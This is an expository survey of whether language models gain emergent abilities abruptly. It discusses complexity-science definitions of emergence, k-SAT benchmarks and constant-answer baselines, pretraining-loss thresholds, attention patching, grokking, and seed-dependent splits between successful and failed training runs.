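Both sides of this argument assume that an emergent ability is one that arrives with a jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reject that assumption in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In complexity science, the study of how large numbers of parts produce collective behaviour, a property is emergent, whether or not it appears abruptly, if the system has organised itself so that a much shorter description predicts what it does. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from the water's pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules.

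Krakauer and colleagues argue that an abrupt jump in performance does not by itself show emergence, because it is no evidence of a new and simpler organisation. They imagine a network that gradually builds an internal program which works only when complete, so performance jumps when training adds the last missing piece, a final control loop. As evidence of emergence, they look for compressed representations inside the network that it actually uses, or for a skill that carries over to different tasks.

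Their best-known example, OthelloGPT, involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained this network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Even this case is uncertain, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. They argue that it isn't clear language models have distinct phases, and that "scale" is a label for very many dimensions, such as the training text or the network's parameters, whereas temperature is a single number. The second objection needs some refinement, because temperature also summarises the motion of countless molecules, and clause density summarises a formula with hundreds of random clauses. Both are good control parameters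 because the one number is nearly enough to predict the system's behaviour. At a given density away from the threshold, either almost all large random 3-SAT formulas have a solution or almost none do. Scale is a less reliable predictor, since a PaLM model beat chance on some BIG-Bench tasks where a larger GPT-3 did not. A jump with increasing scale may therefore reflect better data or training as much as size.

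The demand for internal evidence resembles Zweig and colleagues' demand for an independent marker in k-SAT. It is a reasonable standard for using the word "emergence", but a safety team asks a different question. If a network's hidden program for breaking into computers, for example, starts to work when the network learns its last part, the model has abruptly gained a real capability, whether or not complexity scientists call it emergence.

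### A benchmark made of k-SAT formulas

Random k-SAT formulas make good test questions because a solver can check every answer, a tester can generate new formulas that no model has seen in training, and clause density gives some control over difficulty. They are also the clearest example of a jump that comes from the questions rather than the model.

A program that ignores the formula and always answers "satisfiable" is right whenever the formula has a solution, so its accuracy at any density equals the probability that a formula has a solution. For 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, its accuracy is close to 1 at a density of 3.5. At 5.5, the average number of solutions is 2⁷⁵(7/8)⁴¹², or about 0.05, so the program is right at most about 5% of the time. The drop gets steeper with more variables, and in the limit accuracy falls from 1 to 0 at the threshold.

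If a program always answers "unsatisfiable", its accuracy stays near zero at low clause densities and then rises steeply to 1 as density increases. On an unlabelled plot, this would look just like an emergent ability, and the curve even has a sharp threshold in the strict sense. But the rise comes entirely from the change in the formulas, because the program gives the same answer at every density.

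Some real models come close to this. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 language models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" nearly everywhere, so their accuracy was at or near 1 at the lowest density and fell towards 0 at densities of 5 and above. Only GPT-5 roughly followed the true pattern, but its share of "satisfiable" answers declined later and much more gradually than the real share of satisfiable formulas.

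Other tests show the same bias toward answering "satisfiable". In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) found that Llama3-70B got 53% of satisfiable formulas right but only 16% of unsatisfiable ones. It wrongly claimed a solution in 80% of its completed answers on unsatisfiable formulas. When they told the model to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, its accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13% to 85%. However, a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on those formulas, so this result alone doesn't distinguish better reasoning from a new bias toward answering "unsatisfiable".

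A baseline of 50% can mislead for the same reason. *SATBench* (Anjiang Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into logic puzzles and reported that o4-mini, the strongest model tested, got 65% of the hard unsatisfiable ones right. It compared this score with 50% for random guessing. But on these puzzles, a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" scores 100%, and one that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0%. The 65% therefore mixes the model's skill with its tendency to answer "unsatisfiable".

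In an ordinary benchmark curve, the questions stay the same and the model varies, so a threshold in the questions can't directly cause a jump, but a change in the models' bias toward one answer can. If 90% of a test's formulas are satisfiable, a small model that always answers "unsatisfiable" scores 10% and a larger one that always answers "satisfiable" scores 90%. Accuracy rises by 80 points even though neither model can solve the formulas. Switching to a continuous metric wouldn't reveal this. If the probability of answering "satisfiable" rose gradually with scale, the Brier score would also improve gradually, and a reader might conclude that the models were slowly learning to reason.

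### Surface cues and the dip near the threshold

A slightly better program could divide the number of clauses by the number of variables and answer "satisfiable" if the ratio is below 4.27. For large formulas, it would be right at almost every ratio, but its accuracy would drop to about half close to the threshold. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) finds that the ratio of constraints to variables is also enough to decide most random logic problems written as English sentences, except within a narrow band of ratios.

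Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used the dip near the threshold to look for reasoning. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 on formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. One version presented the formula as a menu puzzle in which each diner likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model had to find a menu that satisfied everyone, or report that none existed.

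Most models did well at low and high densities, but near the threshold their accuracy dropped to about 10%. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. These models also did better on formulas with more solutions. Hazra and colleagues concluded that the models relied on statistical patterns, for instance by treating a long input as a sign that no solution exists.

A crude program reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose it sets each variable to the value that satisfies more of the clauses containing it, and above a density of 6 reports that there is no solution. By a rough estimate, the first rule solves about 80% of ten-variable formulas at a density of 1, 45% at a density of 2 and 7% near 4.3. The second rule is right at least two-thirds of the time above a density of 6, and at least 97% of the time at a density of 8. The program's success rate is therefore high, then low, then high again,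 although it does no search. This supports the view that success at the easy densities is weak evidence of reasoning.

DeepSeek R1 didn't fit that pattern. It was more accurate near the threshold than the other models were even on easy formulas, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many solutions a formula had. Its written reasoning contained recognisable search, in which it tried a value, followed the consequences, and went back when it met a contradiction. It also made clerical errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, and sometimes stopped before it had checked every branch. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, so the two models differ in training and not in size. Hazra and colleagues call the difference a "step-change", and the search behaviour supports that description more than accuracy alone would.

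Hazra and colleagues' formulas have at most ten variables, which is too few for a sharp threshold. Some are unsatisfiable at a density of 2.6, and others are satisfiable at 11. The experiment measures what a model can do unaided. An exhaustive search covers at most 1,024 assignments, and GPT-4 Turbo scored close to 100% at every density when it only had to translate the puzzle for a conventional solver.

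We can't safely assume that formulas near the threshold are hard for models because they are hard for solvers. In random formulas, density and difficulty change together. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates them by comparing two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same density. In the largest size group, a standard solver hit about 51 times as many contradictions on one family as on the other. Llama 3.3 did worse on the family that was harder for the solver (18% correct, against 38% on the other), but Llama 4 did better on it (53% against 22%).

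Llama 4 also got every random satisfiable formula right and every random unsatisfiable one wrong, as the constant program would. Its mixed results on the two structured families show that it did not always give the same answer. Llama 3.3's answers depended on how a formula was written. Verma gave it formulas that encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. It got all of them right in their usual form, but only 7% after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which does not change whether the formulas can be satisfied.

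### Matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues removed these shortcuts by testing formulas in pairs. They started with an unsatisfiable formula whose density was between 3.5 and 4.0, and edited one clause until a solver confirmed that the formula had a solution. They first tried adding or removing a "not", then replacing a variable, and finally deleting the clause. The four-clause formula from the introduction to k-SAT shows how little this takes:

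(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not y or not z)

It has no solution. If the last clause becomes (y or not z), setting y and z to true satisfies everything.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. The program that always answers "satisfiable" is right about one formula in every pair, so its pair score is 0 and its accuracy is 50% at every density, with no jump at the threshold. Counting clauses doesn't help either, because the two formulas have the same number of clauses or differ by one. If a program answers "satisfiable" with probability q without looking at the formula, its pair score is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

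Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs at each number of variables. With 5 or 10 variables, many models scored well. With 25 or more, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, and pair scores often fell below 20%. A coin flip would get a higher pair score, as one would expect if the models heavily favour one answer. For example, a program that answers "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time scores 9%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables, so it was clearly responding to the logic of the formulas. It scored 35% with 50 variables, but only about a fifth of its runs finished, so that score is unreliable. All 12 models are now well behind the best available.

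The pairs are harder than ordinary formulas of the same density. The original formula in each pair is unsatisfiable, so any solution to the edited formula must violate the original version of the edited clause. The edited formula therefore tends to have unusually few solutions, and a model with a low pair score may do better on typical satisfiable formulas.

The pair score is also the kind of all-or-nothing metric that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for creating jumps. If a model classifies each formula correctly with probability r, independently, its pair score is r². Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on pairs of graph-colouring problems, where its accuracy was 77% and its pair score 60%. Independent errors would produce about the same gap, since 0.77² is 0.59, but Zhang and colleagues took it as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning. The stricter score makes a curve somewhat steeper,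 but this is a minor drawback because the score excludes the constant program. Token edit distance and the Brier score make curves smoother, but neither distinguishes a model that solves the formula from one that has only learned which answer is more common.

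## Which jumps remain under a continuous measure?

Some jumps remain under a continuous metric. Much of the evidence comes from plotting one model's performance against training time, whereas Wei and colleagues plotted the performance of finished models against size. A jump in one kind of plot doesn't imply a jump in the other. For example, if models of every size suddenly learned to add halfway through training, a plot of the finished models' performance against size would be flat.

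### A threshold in the pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was an early challenge to Schaeffer and colleagues. It plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, which is a model's average loss on the text it learns from. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens. Every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) and tested it on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against computation. For these models, then, loss is a better control parameter than scale.

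On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as history and law), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on these four.

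The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same loss threshold. A model that is only guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. Here the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all four options, so a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score did improve early in training, but it fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

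Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the smooth LaMDA curves that Schaeffer and colleagues published. If those scores were divided by the number of options, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model did better. That scaling is a guess, but if it is right, the smooth improvement among the smaller models doesn't show that they were getting better at the tasks.

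The curve has a kink rather than a jump, like the magnetisation curve of cooling iron. The flat part may still rise slightly, though. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, so a slow gain of a fraction of a point would be hard to see. The check with continuous metrics also left out GSM8K, where an answer needs several correct steps, so the chain model could still explain the late start there.

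It is not clear why four such different tests share a threshold. The need to learn how multiple-choice questions work may not explain it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder. The threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and on how they divided it into tokens, so it can't be used to predict when other models will improve.

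### Abrupt learning of attention patterns

A more direct test is to look inside a model as it acquires a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs, started from different random parameters. Each run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, up to step 143,000.

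They used four simple tasks, each with a single correct next token:

- **Copying:** after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should continue with 9.
- **Repetition in context:** if "atten" was followed by "tion" earlier in the text, the model should write "tion" the next time "atten" appears.
- **Pattern completion:** the model should give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** in a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient.

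The researchers mostly tested one example of each task. They counted a skill as acquired once the correct token became the model's most likely prediction. The probability of that token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models reached this point earlier on average, while some runs of the smaller models never did.

The answer is a single token, so there is no chain of steps to turn gradual progress into a jump. But a plot of probability can still hide early progress near zero. A language model gives every token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token's lead over all the others is z, its probability is

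p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A steady rise in z therefore produces an S-shaped curve in p, and z has to rise by about 4.4 to take p from 10% to 90%. If z rose that much within 1,000 steps, the same pace over the whole run would raise it by more than 600. So a steady climb can't explain a jump of that size between two checkpoints. The change may still be gradual within those 1,000 steps, which cover about 2 billion tokens of Pythia training.

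### What patching shows

The researchers traced the jumps to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. A model has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of the information they carry. The head's output is the product SV, where S is the full set of weights, called the attention pattern, and V is the information.

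Patching tests whether one part of a model is responsible for a change in behaviour by copying that part's activity from one run into another. Baherwani and colleagues used the last checkpoint before a skill appeared and the first one after it. They ran the later checkpoint on the task and recorded one head's attention weights, S′. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text but replaced that head's attention weights with S′, so its output became S′V. The information V and everything else still came from the earlier checkpoint. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token for each head, then ranked the heads by their effect.

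Patching up to 16 of the top heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do nearly everything the task needed except direct its attention to the right tokens. For the copying task, the model needed both a head that had learned to attend to the previous token and another that had learned to attend to the token that should be copied.

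This is good evidence that the jump reflects a change inside the model. An attention pattern can be described without mentioning the success rate, so it goes some way towards being the kind of independent marker that Zweig and colleagues demanded for k-SAT. But the researchers chose the heads by how much they helped with the same example being tested, and the patch gives the earlier model part of the solution by pointing it to the token it should use. It is somewhat reassuring that, for different examples of copying, the sets of top heads in the 410-million-parameter models overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random.

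A model's performance may improve less abruptly on a whole task than on a single example. Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned different examples of the same task at different times, so they tested single examples. They also note that their models are small and their tasks simple.

### Why attention patterns can be hard to learn gradually

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which it is known. In the first task, the model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the random bits and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. Each new bit has its own three positions, which stay fixed throughout training.

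The loss on each predicted bit stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the correct three bits. Such plateaus are likely in this task because a model that uses two of the three bits correctly and ignores the third still predicts no better than a coin flip. No measure of the predictions can detect that partial progress, whereas in a chain of independent steps, a continuous metric reveals progress that exact match hides.

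To test whether attention was the obstacle, the researchers pushed every head towards the correct positions. The plateau disappeared and the model learned almost at once. In a harder version, each new bit depended on eight of the 16 old ones, which gives 12,870 possible combinations instead of 560. An ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a model with the push learned in fewer than 1,000.

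The second task used rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows made the plateau longer and the improvement more abrupt. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the push towards the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length.

More attention heads also helped the models learn. The researchers suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This could help explain why larger Pythia models acquire skills earlier.

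### Grokking and gradual mechanisms

The mechanism behind a sudden improvement in a continuous metric can develop gradually. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained the networks on some of the entries in tables of mathematical operations and tested them on the rest.

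In their best-known example, the operation was division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training half of the table within 1,000 steps, but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. Its accuracy on that half showed little improvement before step 100,000.

Grokking in this example was very late but not especially sudden. The improvement from the first signs of success to near-perfect accuracy took up to 900,000 steps, or about nine-tenths of the training. It looks quicker in the plot because the time axis is logarithmic.

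The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On another operation, when the network was trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median learning time by 40% to 50%. If that rate held across the whole range, cutting the data from 30% to 25% would make learning take five to eight times as long.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of all possible pairs. Accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

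The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It places each number a at the angle 2πka/113, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. For every possible answer c, it then calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which equals 1 only when c is correct. A wrong answer can still come close to 1 for a single value of k, so the network combines five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. The researchers confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one key frequency made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies made it 70% better.

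They then applied two new measures to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the rotation method works without the rest of the network's output. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and tests what remains on the training data, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which means the rotation method was gradually taking over, but the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. From epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, the network discarded its memorised answers and the test loss dropped suddenly. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pushing parameters towards zero, probably caused this. It favours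 the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters than memorisation.

Test loss, a continuous metric, barely changed while the new mechanism formed, then fell sharply when the old one disappeared. An all-or-nothing scoring rule therefore can't explain a jump in loss, but the jump doesn't show that the new mechanism appeared at that moment. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual amplification of the new mechanism, followed by a clean-up that removes the old one. The clean-up was fairly abrupt even by their measures of the network's internals, since the size of the parameters dropped sharply and the network concentrated much more strongly on a few frequencies.

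The two measures would not have given an early warning, because the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after some time. Memorisation therefore explains why test loss falls later than training loss, but not every abrupt drop in loss.

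Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data. Late success on new data is therefore not by itself a sign that a network has reorganised its internal mechanisms.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

Conversely, a model may learn individual skills abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, just as a benchmark average can rise smoothly while individual tasks flip from failure to success.

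Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced POLCA, a method for finding such steps. It splits each change in a token's loss among the directions in which training moved the model's parameters. The contribution of one direction is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. The method then groups tokens whose loss changed in a similar way along the same direction.

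The researchers tried POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

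POLCA is good at finding skills that the total loss mixes together, but the evidence that the model learned them abruptly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call the breakthrough hidden if that moment comes after the average loss has levelled off. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so this figure measures when the change began, not how sharp it was.

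A sudden improvement along one direction may also have no visible effect on what the model can do. If movement in other directions makes the same prediction worse, the total loss on that token can stay smooth. POLCA then shows an internal change that someone using the model would not notice.

### A claimed phase transition in a small transformer

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) argue that several continuous measures of a model's writing change together while its loss falls smoothly. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, in five runs. At each checkpoint they had the model write text and counted each word as correct if it appeared in the training data.

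Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The researchers also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which has a variance-to-mean ratio of 1. For correct words, the ratio started near 1 and ended well below it. For incorrect words, it did the reverse. A measure of the overall difference from a Poisson distribution also changed in the same period.

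A much simpler process would produce the exchange that Hong and Hong treat as a sign that the model's use of words became more ordered. Suppose every word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the ratio is q. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

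A model that makes fewer mistakes is therefore enough to produce the exchange, without any hidden order. This calculation doesn't explain every detail, such as why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the change while the second measure peaked. But it shows that the two ratios are not independent evidence, because both can follow from the share of correct words. That share is itself based on all-or-nothing scoring, since one wrong character usually makes a word incorrect. The researchers chose continuous measures to avoid the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, but they calculated most of these measures from a yes-or-no judgement about each word.

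The rise in word length is better evidence that something changed, and it fits the texts themselves, in which, for example, the model first wrote "y" and "yo" and later "you". But this measure comes from the same generated text, so an independent marker would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's attention patterns. Hong and Hong tested only one size of model and leave finite-size scaling and the study of the model's internal mechanisms to future work. Their experiment supports a fairly quick improvement in spelling, but not a phase transition.

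### Models in which a transition can be derived

Researchers can derive a phase transition mathematically for some simplified networks. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024), by Hugo Cui and colleagues, analyses a single attention layer that can attend to words by their position or by their meaning. The task it has to learn involves both.

The control parameter is α, the number of training examples divided by the dimension of the vectors that represent the words. The researchers let both numbers go to infinity with their ratio fixed. In this limit, a few order parameters describe the solution with the lowest training loss. One measures how closely the layer's learned parameters line up with the vectors that encode position, and another how closely they line up with the rule for using meaning.

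Below a critical value of α, the best solution relies on position and has zero overlap with the rule for meaning. Above this value, the best solution relies on meaning, and the error on new examples drops noticeably. The transition occurs where the two solutions have equal training loss, so the order parameters jump but the lowest training loss does not. Plotting only this loss, a continuous metric, against α would show at most a change of slope, even though the transition is real.

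Of all the examples from machine learning, this one comes closest to k-SAT. The number of examples per dimension corresponds to the clause density, and the dimension to the number of variables. Researchers can vary the two independently and take a proper limit. But the result describes the best possible solution for a given amount of data, so it doesn't imply that a model would switch suddenly during training or that a larger model would suddenly gain an ability.

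*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) makes a similar argument about grokking. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues instead model the sudden learning of new combinations of concepts as percolation, in which a giant cluster forms once training has linked enough concepts together.

### What counts as system size

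A steep curve from one finite model can't establish a phase transition, because the strict definition depends on what happens as the system grows. According to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), a proper test of grokking requires researchers to vary a clearly defined system size, measure something inside the network, and rule out a smooth change that only looks abrupt. They must test separately whether the transition is first-order or continuous. The paper also mentions a rival account, in which grokking is a slow, glass-like relaxation with no phase transition.

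It is not obvious what the system size should be. For modular addition, it could be the modulus, such as 113, or the width of the network. For the rows of coloured cells, it could be the length of the row, and for a language model, the number of parameters or the length of the text. These choices can give different answers. Most benchmark plots already use the number of parameters as the control parameter, so it can't also be the system size.

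Suppose a network's accuracy rises from 10% to 90% between epochs 9,000 and 11,000. The transition lasts 2,000 epochs and is centred on epoch 10,000, so its relative width is about 20%. The threshold is sharp only if this percentage keeps shrinking in larger networks. The experiments with coloured cells were a partial test of this. Longer rows made the improvement more abrupt but also delayed it, and Baherwani and colleagues did not report how its width changed relative to the delay.

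Even a shrinking window would not be enough. Suppose the strength x of some mechanism grows in proportion to its current value until it approaches its maximum of 1:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x)

Here r is the growth rate. An epidemic in a well-mixed population follows the same equation. If x starts at one in a million, it takes about 13.8/r to reach 50%, but only 4.4/r, or 32% as long, to go from 10% to 90%. If x starts at one in a trillion, this ratio falls to 16%. So if larger networks start with a weaker trace of the mechanism, their curves will look increasingly abrupt, although the mechanism follows the same smooth equation at every size. To distinguish this from a phase transition, researchers need an internal measure that detects the mechanism while it is still weak.

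### From training time to scale

Abrupt learning during training can also create a jump between finished models of different sizes. Suppose a small model needs 300,000 steps to learn a skill, a medium-sized one 150,000 and a large one 100,000. If training stops at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, only the large model has the skill. With another 10,000 steps, the medium-sized model would have it too. The size at which the skill appears therefore depends on when training stops, and is weak evidence of how large a model must be to learn it.

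How steep this jump looks depends on how quickly the learning time falls with size and how much it varies between runs. If the learning time falls slowly and varies a lot, the average success rate rises gradually with scale, even if every model learns the skill abruptly.

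## What if identical training runs split into successes and failures?

Whether a model learns a skill before training stops depends partly on chance. Training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different models.

A plot of success rate against scale usually shows only one run at each size, because training is expensive. For example, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most of its settings, since its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

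Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of the same small models for *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They argue that each run either learns a skill or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it changes gradually with model size. A plot with only one run per size can then show a sudden jump.

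### Two clusters of runs

The first task was addition. The researchers trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards so that they could compute each carry before using it, and labels showed which digits belonged together. The second task was counting from one number to another, with at most 30 numbers per sequence in training and 60 in the test. Both tasks test whether a model has learned a rule that works beyond the lengths it was trained on. At each size, the researchers trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width (the number of attention heads per layer).

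At many sizes, the exact-match scores were bimodal, meaning that they clustered around one very low value and one very high value. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 100%. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the average score rises by only 10 points, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 100%. As with the biased coin, this jump doesn't require any special change at the point where successes become the majority.

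On addition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped at one size, but the average score, the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average among those runs mostly rose gradually.

A plot with one run per size shows one random draw from each of these populations. Suppose the share of successful runs at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. About 57% of such plots would show a single clean jump from failure to success, though the jump would not always come at the same size. In about 41%, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

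In the counting experiment, scores rose almost steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others, although the data and settings were the same. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the runs comparable, because the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

The share of successful runs can also fall as models get larger. When the researchers widened the counting models at a fixed depth, the average score fell over a range of widths before recovering, but the average among successful runs (those scoring above 50%) kept improving. Over that range, wider models found the general rule less often but applied it better when they did.

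### The sudden appearance of the second cluster

One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. Every run failed in the smallest addition models. With three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, a cluster of very successful runs appeared beside the failures without gradually separating from them. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one population would have to move to match those in another. The distance to the largest models' scores dropped sharply when the second cluster appeared. It changed more gradually at the larger size where success became the most common result.

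The researchers interpret the first of these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. The counting results support this, because every one-layer model was almost perfect at the length it had trained on and failed at twice that length. But the steps between sizes were large. Going from two layers to three makes a model 50% deeper, and going from one head to two doubles its width. Since there are no sizes in between, the experiment can't show whether the chance of success jumps there or climbs steeply.

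In either case, models can learn the skill at a smaller size than a typical single-run plot would suggest. A developer who trained one model of that size would probably see it fail, and might wrongly conclude that no model of that size could learn the skill.

### Checks with continuous metrics

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters by itself. As in the chain model, small differences in per-digit reliability become large differences in the success rate on a 40-digit answer.

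Zhao and colleagues therefore took the largest loss on any token in each answer rather than the average loss, because errors are rare. If a model gives one correct digit out of 40 a probability of only 1%, that digit has a loss of 4.6 but adds just 0.12 to the average. With the largest loss, the two clusters remained, though they were clearer on the addition task than on the counting task, where the failures were more spread out.

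The smallest probability that each model gave to any correct token also fell into two clusters, but this is weaker evidence. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so if models differ widely in how strongly they favour the correct token, their probabilities pile up near both limits, even when the underlying scores form one broad cluster.

A grammar task provides better evidence, because the two groups of models visibly follow different rules. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. In most of the 80 runs with six-layer models, the model followed the correct rule almost every time, but in some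 it followed the wrong one almost every time.

The three-layer runs formed only one cluster, at about 70%, because the models applied neither rule consistently. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, the average would still have been about 70%, even though almost every model would have behaved differently from the three-layer ones.

The average over seeds can also jump. In the same task, the researchers varied the share of training sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%, even though some runs still learned the wrong rule. Averaging therefore smooths a jump only if the chance of success changes gradually.

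### Splits on a real benchmark

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of pretrained language models. They randomized the parameters of the last attention layer and of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of English news and MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the version with 0.5 billion parameters and 20 of the version with 1.5 billion.

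Questions made up 5%, 10% or more than 20% of the mixture. At 10%, the smaller model's MMLU results fell into separate clusters. The researchers checked this with a dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. The test gave p < 0.001, so a single-peaked population would produce a departure this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

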